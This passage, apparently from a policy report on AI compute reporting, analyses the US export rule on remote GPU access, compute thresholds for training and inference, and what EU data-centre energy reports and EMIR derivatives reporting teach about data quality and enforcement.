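TPP adds up across chips, so the limit corresponds to a different number of units for each product. These are the smallest numbers that exceed it, by National Law Review's count:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
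| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

Over a year (31,536,000 seconds), at a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, 758 H100s deliver

758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 0.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A customer just below the limit could therefore train a model at the EU's threshold in a little over a year, but would need more than ten years for one at 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit is strict for training frontier models but looser for inference. At 20% utilisation and 100 trillion operations per reply, the same chips could produce about 130 million chatbot replies a day, enough for a large commercial service.

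The limit is low by earlier standards. The cluster threshold in the revoked executive order was about 130 times higher, although it applied to all clusters, not only those serving restricted countries. According to National Law Review, guidance to exporters in May 2025 was to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the new limit would use only about 1 megawatt before cooling.

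### Checks on the customer's customers

Suppliers have to collect enough information about a data centre's own customer checks to show BIS that they did not know of a prohibited use. The checks must cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

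The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Norway bought 2,000 H100s for local companies and two years later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm, the operator would need BIS's permission, even if another company had imported the chips. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance, according to a separate article in the National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale adds that data centres abroad run by US companies get no exception. Data centres that already provided this much capacity to restricted-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

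The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips in Norway is therefore covered, but one that rents 10,000 in Virginia is not. This makes sense for an export rule, but any estimate based on it of how much US-designed compute Chinese companies use would leave out the country with the most AI data centres.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a restricted-country company or provide models to one. This is the closest any of these thresholds comes to covering individual deployments, but TPP is a poor unit for it. Suppose a model provider runs 10,000 H100s in one data centre and Chinese companies account for 5% of its tokens. Their average share is 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit.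 But the provider's servers process everyone's requests together, so in another sense the Chinese companies have access to all 10,000 chips, or 158 million TPP, which is 13 times the limit.

### Reports on shipments and recommendation systems

The rule's monthly reports cover chip shipments, not how the chips are used. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients that are headquartered in the US or have a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports each shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

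BIS could use these reports to build part of the chip register that compute accounting requires. If a supplier sent 5,000 chips to a US cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary in March, BIS would know about the shipment by the start of April, but the report would not show who rented the chips in May.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems requires more information about use. A recommender system ranks products or content for users, as online shops and social networks do. To qualify, the customer must use the capacity only for this purpose, and the system must not generate new text, images or other content. The supplier files a report that includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. This report links one customer to one purpose and the capacity set aside for it, which no other rule in the comparison requires, but it does not show how much of that capacity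 the customer used.

BIS would have trouble checking the stated purpose from outside, because a ranking system and a chatbot both perform inference, and the experiments described earlier did not test whether power signals can be used to distinguish them. Operators may also be unable to rely on the exemption. Katten points out that the rule's preamble lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days and then requires a licence, which seems to contradict the exemption in the rule itself.

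### Whether BIS has the authority

US export law gives BIS power over the movement of goods, software and technology, but renting out a chip moves none of these. In advice quoted by WilmerHale, BIS used to say that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider sends the user nothing that the regulations control.

BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which had not become law when the rule came out. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new legislation, and finds it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The government may also have been divided, since BIS (2026) described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

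The rule's defence is that it controls what happens to exported hardware. BIS can already block the export of a chip for a prohibited use, and the rule treats a later change to such a use as a new transfer within the foreign country. This argument seems fairly strong for future shipments, where a supplier asks to export a chip and BIS sets conditions, but it is weaker for a chip that has been in the same rack since 2024. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing data centre would breach if it kept operating without a licence. The stated consequence, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that such data centres would "face future export restrictions". That threat would still worry an operator that planned to buy more chips, even if a court ruled that BIS had no power over the old ones.

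A 2023 control requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, explained that this covered exports to such companies wherever they were located. In November, BIS said that the control had also always covered chips exported on such a company's behalf, including when the company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. It advised companies that had broken the control under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable".

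If BIS is right, the two controls cover different cases. A Chinese company that uses 400 of the 600 H100s in a small data centre has access to only 6.3 million TPP, but the 2023 control applies because it is the main user. A company that uses 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a large data centre is a minor customer, but it exceeds the new limit.

### How much use a threshold covers

Drafters of a threshold for inference would want to know how much compute it would cover before they fixed its size. That depends on how unequally deployments use compute. For illustration, suppose that a million deployments follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second-largest uses half as much as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. The share of the largest n deployments is

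share = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000).

The largest 100 deployments would account for 36% of compute, the largest 1,000 for 52% and the largest 10,000 for 68%. Each tenfold increase in reports adds about 16 percentage points. To get from 52% to 68%, the regulator would have to process 9,000 more reports, and the remaining 990,000 deployments would still use almost a third of the compute.

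These figures change a great deal if use is slightly more or less equal. In a more general version, the deployment at rank r uses an amount proportional to 1/rˢ, where a higher s means greater inequality:

| Deployments that report | s = 0.8 | s = 1 (Zipf) | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 100 | 11% | 36% | 68% |
| Largest 1,000 | 21% | 52% | 82% |
| Largest 10,000 | 36% | 68% | 91% |

If s is 1.2, reports from 100 deployments would cover as much compute as reports from 10,000 would if s were 1. Nobody seems to have published a measured distribution of compute across AI deployments, so a drafter can't tell which column is closest to the actual distribution.

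The closest good measurement is of ordinary data-centre work. *Borg: the Next Generation* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) analysed a month of jobs on eight of Google's computing clusters and found that the top 1% of jobs used over 99% of the resources, compared with 68% for the top 1% of deployments in the Zipf example. If AI deployments resembled Google's jobs, a short list of deployments would cover nearly all compute use. But a job is a single task that may run on a cluster for seconds or weeks, while a deployment is a customer's continuing use, so the two distributions could be very different.

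Before setting a reporting threshold in law, a government could make a one-off request to model providers for token totals by account, without names. These totals would show how many accounts exceed any proposed threshold, which would help the government avoid choosing one that produces far too few or far too many reports. The request would take each provider little work.

Even a list that covered 91% of compute could easily miss a small fraud operation.

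### Work divided among providers

Customers can fall below a threshold by dividing their work among cloud operators. Suppose each operator must report any customer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer needs 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the developer rents from three operators and uses 0.4 × 10²⁵ at each, none of them has to report it. The developer may have done this to avoid the law or because no single operator had enough chips, and the operators' records would look the same in both cases.

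To catch a developer that divides its work among ten operators, the government would have to lower the threshold to a tenth of its current level. In the Zipf example, that would produce ten times as many reports, and most of the new ones would come from customers who had not divided their work.

Adding up related use is more precise, but someone has to track the total. An earlier US export rule counted chip shipments by recipient. It let companies ship small quantities without a licence, up to a total of 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per recipient per calendar year. BIS applied this limit to all exporters' shipments combined, including those that passed through different intermediaries, so a buyer could not get a second allowance by using another seller. However, each exporter could see only its own sales and had to rely on others to know how much of the allowance remained. BIS removed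 this exception with the November 2026 rule.

The new rule instead adds up capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link between them is enough. The 2023 executive order counted only machines in one data centre, so two connected sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have stayed below its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second.

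This change is likely to become more important, because power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond a single building. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join clusters in different regions. But large cloud companies also balance workloads and replicate data between sites every day, so an operator's whole international network might count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the chips that serve restricted-country customers separate from the rest, which would make it much easier to tell how much capacity those customers have.

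Adding up compute across linked sites does not help when a customer rents from several unrelated ones. Laws that place the duty on the developer handle this better. The EU and California thresholds count a model's total training compute, however many cloud companies supplied it, and the developer knows that total. But the developer also has a reason to understate it. A regulator could check the total by requiring the developer to list its compute providers, then asking each provider for the developer's bills. Operators would not have to report every customer, although a dishonest developer might leave a provider off the list.

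Developers can also modify models that others have trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that does this generally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit exempts thousands of small firms that adjust existing models, but it also excludes modifications that use little compute and might make a model more dangerous.

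### The debate over training thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made the best-known case against the thresholds then in EU and US policy. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data, further training and more computation when the model is used can all improve it without a larger initial training run.

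One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass), so their training compute was about

- Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Hooker also criticised the lack of clear rules for counting operations, for instance when a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs. She recommended thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

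Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) defended a more limited use of thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They see training compute as a first filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look but does not by itself determine what a developer must do. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a high threshold exempts small companies and universities, which can't afford to reach it. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure risk more directly, but someone has to decide which models to test, and testing is possible only once a model exists.

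Like Hooker, Pistillo and colleagues want thresholds that governments can revise and combine with other measures, but they disagree with her about how much danger lies below the threshold. The threshold selects models for closer review, which can clear a harmless model that was selected but can't catch a dangerous one that wasn't. Hooker's argument has become stronger on this point since 2024, as open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months and extra inference has made modest models more capable. But the most capable models still come from a few developers with very large amounts of compute, so the threshold still catches the models it was mainly designed to catch.

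A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as compute gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would instead cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

Whether a fixed or relative threshold is better depends on its purpose. A relative threshold suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff who want to watch the frontier. But it would release a model from scrutiny once others had overtaken it, even if the model could still help someone make a weapon. It also requires everyone to know the size of the largest training run, which its developer may want to keep secret. Existing laws leave the adjustment to officials. The European Commission can change the EU's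 threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the state should update its definitions.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base the trigger on the company rather than the model. A law might cover any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The law would still cover such a company however it divided its compute among models, or between training and inference. California's revenue test is a partial step in this direction, but it applies only to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company-level trigger would suit compute reporting well because it would cover internal projects that never lead to a released model, but lawmakers would still have to decide which deployments a covered company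 must report.

A regulator could set the threshold by rank and require each model provider to list its 200 largest customers. The number of reports would stay the same however fast AI use grew. With ten providers, the regulator would receive 2,000 entries, a manageable number, and could add up the use of any customer that appeared on several lists. But a customer that ranked 201st with all ten providers would appear on no list, even if its combined use put it among the largest in the country.

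## How existing reporting systems have performed

The US rule of November 2026 is too new to evaluate, and none of the laws compared so far requires regular reporting of inference compute. The best evidence comes from two EU reporting systems on related subjects. The EU has collected yearly energy reports from data centres since 2024 and daily reports on derivatives, a type of financial contract, since 2014.

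### Data centres in the EU

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires a yearly report from any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough to run about 400 H100s. Operators report their energy and water use, the waste heat they reuse, their data traffic, and the capacity of their servers and storage. The first reports covered 2023 and were due by 15 September 2024.

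In that round 770 data centres filed, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by the consultancy EY and two research institutes. Its authors used trade directories and national associations to estimate that the EU had 2,199 data centres, so about 35% filed. The share varied widely between countries:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Filed | Share |
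|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Six countries with no usable reports | 173 | 0 | 0% |

The 35% is not a compliance rate, because some of the 2,199 data centres are probably too small to have to report, and about 100 of the 770 that filed were themselves below the 500-kilowatt threshold. Nobody knows how many data centres are above the threshold, because no country could supply a full count of those on its territory. Without a register, officials can't contact operators they don't know about. Requests to associations and authorities in countries with little or no data drew one reply, which gave ranges instead of exact figures.

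The reports that did arrive contained basic errors. The EU's reporting software had no automatic checks, so analysts had to look for impossible entries afterwards. One of their tests checked only whether a data centre's power in kilowatts was smaller than its yearly energy use in kilowatt-hours. About 3% failed, although any site that uses the equivalent of more than one hour at full power in a year should pass.

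A few reporting errors can distort an average. The mean installed power was 17,075 kilowatts, although half of the data centres reported 1,287 or less. Dividing the mean energy use, 19.8 million kilowatt-hours, by the mean power gives 1,160 hours at full power, or 13% of the year. The same calculation with Germany's averages gives 55%. The source report lists extreme values and confusion over units as suspected causes of some of its odd averages. If a single 5-megawatt site entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts, the mean across 770 sites would rise by about 6,500 kilowatts.

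Overall, the study classes 76.8% of reporting data centres as reliable and only 151 as unreliable. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that 183 failed the test of hours at full power.

The reports also contain very little about AI. According to the study, the reports' measure of server capacity may not capture the performance of servers with graphics chips, which do most AI work. Many operators can't measure server capacity because they run colocation sites, where customers install their own servers and the operator provides space, power and cooling. Colocation sites made up 54% of the sites in the data. Their operators often have no access to figures on customers' equipment, or have signed contracts that forbid sharing them.

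Reports on 2023 were still arriving in June 2025, nine months after the deadline, and the study came out in July. By then the figures were two years old, counting from the middle of 2023. If a company's compute tripled every year, as OpenAI's roughly did, its reported use would have been a ninth of its use when the study came out.

### The second round and what the data is for

More data centres filed in the second round, at least in the Netherlands. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counts 104 Dutch reports on 2024, 24 more than the year before. Estimates of the number of data centres in the country range from 184 to 289. Of those that filed, 27%, which account for 48% of the reported floor space, left out their total energy use, the energy used by their computing equipment, or both.

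These figures imply that the sites with missing energy data were on average about 2.5 times as large as the rest, so a statistician can't fill the gap by assuming that they resemble the others. Across the EU, confidentiality concerns compromised the second round, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026).

The European Commission is using the data anyway, publishing totals on an online dashboard and preparing an efficiency label and minimum standards. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a draft law from July 2026 would grade each data centre from A to G on its energy and water efficiency. The first labels would appear by 15 August 2027, and the Commission would have until the end of 2028 to review whether to require audits of the reported figures. Linklaters expects the label to affect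 access to green finance and public contracts, which would give operators a stronger reason to make their figures look good while audits are not required.

The scheme has partly achieved its original purpose. Several hundred plausible reports are enough to show, for instance, that large data centres generally waste less energy on cooling than small ones. They aren't enough to calculate the total energy use of EU data centres, and they were never meant to show who uses the computers inside.

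### Announced systems in China, Malaysia and the United States

China's national platform, the China Computing Power Platform, is meant to gather figures on computing capacity from provincial platforms and help customers find unused capacity. Officials have announced that provinces are connected to it. A connection allows provinces to send data, but it doesn't show what share of operators report, how often they update their figures, or whether anyone checks those figures against meters or bills. The announcements are therefore weak evidence that central monitoring works. Operators have a commercial reason to list idle chips, because the platform can help them find customers, but they have less reason to report chips already in use.

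Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The investment and trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on 12 November (The Vanguard USA, 2026). He said some companies had rented data-centre space, imported chips and then re-exported them. He also said 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating, so a law passed soon would cover many sites from their first day.

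Comparing a company's chip imports with its site's power draw could expose some re-exports. If a company imported 8,000 H100s, the servers containing them should draw about 10 megawatts when busy, before cooling. If the site drew only 3 megawatts, some of the chips might be idle, still in their boxes or in another country, and an inspector would have to visit to find out. The minister did not say whether there would be inspections, or whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers. Without serial numbers, a company could show an inspector the same chips at two sites.

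A bill that Representative Don Beyer introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it covers inference as well as training (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The threshold is a hundred times the EU's and is enough to power roughly 40,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Only 55 data centres reported more than 10 megawatts in the EU's first round, so a 50-megawatt threshold there would have produced very few reports.

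The bill would require operators to report environmental impacts, but not a breakdown of their computing work. The agency could fine an operator only after a report was six months late, and the bill doesn't set the amount of the fine. It would give the agency no extra money to run the scheme.

### Derivatives reports after 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of gas. During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators did not know who owed what to whom under these contracts. Governments responded by requiring companies to report these trades to central databases called trade repositories. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), both parties must report a trade within one business day and also report each later change. The repositories check the reports and pass them to the authorities.

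The system has 167,000 reporting parties, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data Webinar* (2025). ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) lists 13.8 billion reported events for 2025. Regulators receive more detailed data, and receive it faster, than they would under almost any proposal for monitoring compute.

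But the two reports of a trade often disagreed. To combine them, a repository pairs the reports that carry the same trade identifier, then checks whether details such as the amount and end date match. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* reports that only 40% of swaps, a common type of derivative, were properly matched. ESMA disclosed this figure, thought to be its first official matching rate, only after the news service Risk.net made a freedom of information request.

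Unpaired reports make it difficult to calculate even a simple total. Suppose a repository holds 200 reports of trades worth €1 million each, and 30% of the reports are unpaired. The 140 paired reports represent 70 trades. The other 60 could be both sides of 30 trades with mistyped identifiers, or one side of 60 trades that the other party never reported. The true total could be from €100 million to €130 million. If only 10% of the reports were unpaired, the range would be €100 million to €110 million.

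In 2024 the EU introduced a common file format for all reports and a worldwide system of product codes. Repositories had been rejecting 1.4% of reports, according to Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*, but the rate rose to about 20% when the new rules took effect, then fell to between 1% and 2.5% within a year. Companies also had to update 12 million older contracts to the new standard.

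Other errors became less common over the following year and a half, as ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) shows:

| Problem | Earlier share of records | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Report has no partner | About 30% (mid-2024) | 10–12% |
| Value of the contract is missing | Over 25% (spring 2025) | About 10% |
| Value is out of date | 25% (mid-2024) | Under 5% |
| End date is blank or abnormal | About 11% (mid-2024) | About 2% |

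These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier matching rate of 40%, because paired reports can still disagree about the details. But after nearly 12 years of reporting, about one report in ten was still unpaired.

The reports have proved useful despite their faults. During the energy crisis of 2022–2023, national regulators checked them almost daily for signs of trouble. When several US regional banks ran into difficulty in 2023, regulators used them to find out which companies in their own countries were exposed. ESMA has also used them to set the size at which a company must pass its trades through a clearing house, an intermediary that guarantees payment. Before proposing a threshold, it calculated how many companies each option would cover. Nobody can yet do this for AI deployments. The European Central Bank still finds that the quality of the data limits how it can use the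 reports.

### Where the comparison fails

An interest rate swap is a fairly standard product: its amount, currency, rate and end date describe most of it, and one product code can cover thousands of similar contracts. A unit of inference has no such standard description, because some tokens need more compute than others and no code records what an answer is for.

Each party to a swap keeps its own record and must report it. But a model provider's customers can't fully check its token count, so a regulator would have no independent record to compare with the provider's report.

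The number of records would also be far greater. Ansari notes that identity checks on users of AI services would have to handle many small requests, many of them generated by software. The large provider in the earlier example handles 10 trillion tokens a day, or 20 billion replies at 500 tokens each. That provider alone would produce more records in a day than all of the EU's derivatives reporting did in 2025.

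Many derivatives also run for months or years, which gave companies time to correct their records of the 12 million older contracts. But an inference request ends in seconds, and its logs may be gone before anyone notices that two sets of figures disagree.

The comparison with EMIR works much better for chip rental. A cloud contract is between two companies with separate accounts, often lasts for months, and covers an easily described product, such as 10,000 H100s for 30 days. There are also far fewer of these contracts than chatbot requests. But EMIR exempts trades within a single company, and the chips Google uses for its own models raise the same problem, because there is no second party to report.

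### What this means for compute reports

Both systems show the value of common identifiers. A regulator could give every large compute contract a number, which the operator and the customer would both put on their reports. If a developer rented from three operators but reported only two contracts, the third operator's report would have no match, and the regulator would know which two companies to contact. The regulator would also need a register of data centres, which the EU scheme lacked, to find operators that had filed nothing.

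Definitions matter just as much, and changing them is disruptive. The new derivatives standard improved the data, but only after about a year of extra errors. A compute regulator might face this problem more often, because AI companies keep changing their models and how they run them. It could reduce the disruption by collecting quantities that stay meaningful, such as chip-hours by chip type and tokens by model, and converting them to FLOP itself. If it changed its conversion method, it could then recalculate old figures without asking companies to report again.

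ESMA similarly decided in December 2024 to end separate reports on share trading, which supplied the summary figures it used to calculate trading rules for each share. It chose to use records of individual transactions instead. In a comparison of the old and new data, more than 90% of shares kept the same values on several measures, although the results differed more for some shares from outside the European Economic Area. The change reduced the reporting burden, but it was possible only because regulators already had the detailed records.

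Automatic checks would catch many errors before they entered a total. Derivatives repositories return a faulty report to the company that sent it, while the EU's data-centre software accepted faulty entries, which analysts had to find months later. A check on compute reports could reject any report claiming more chip-hours than the declared chips could provide, but a regulator would need a matching report or an inspection to verify a plausible figure.

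Someone also has to follow up the errors that software finds. In one exercise, ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 reporting companies about 228 problems with derivatives data. A year later, companies had at least halved the number of misreported contracts in 149 of these cases (65%). ESMA attributes most of the improvement to this follow-up work. Fines probably contributed less, since fines for breaking the reporting rules totaled only €90,000 across the EU in 2024.

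This work needs specialists. European financial regulators have more than 300 experts in a network that develops supervisory software, and by 2025 they had started or completed over 400 projects on derivatives and other financial data. A compute regulator could start with fewer experts because it would have far fewer companies to supervise. It would still need people who understand both chips and accounts, and have time to call a company when two reports conflict.
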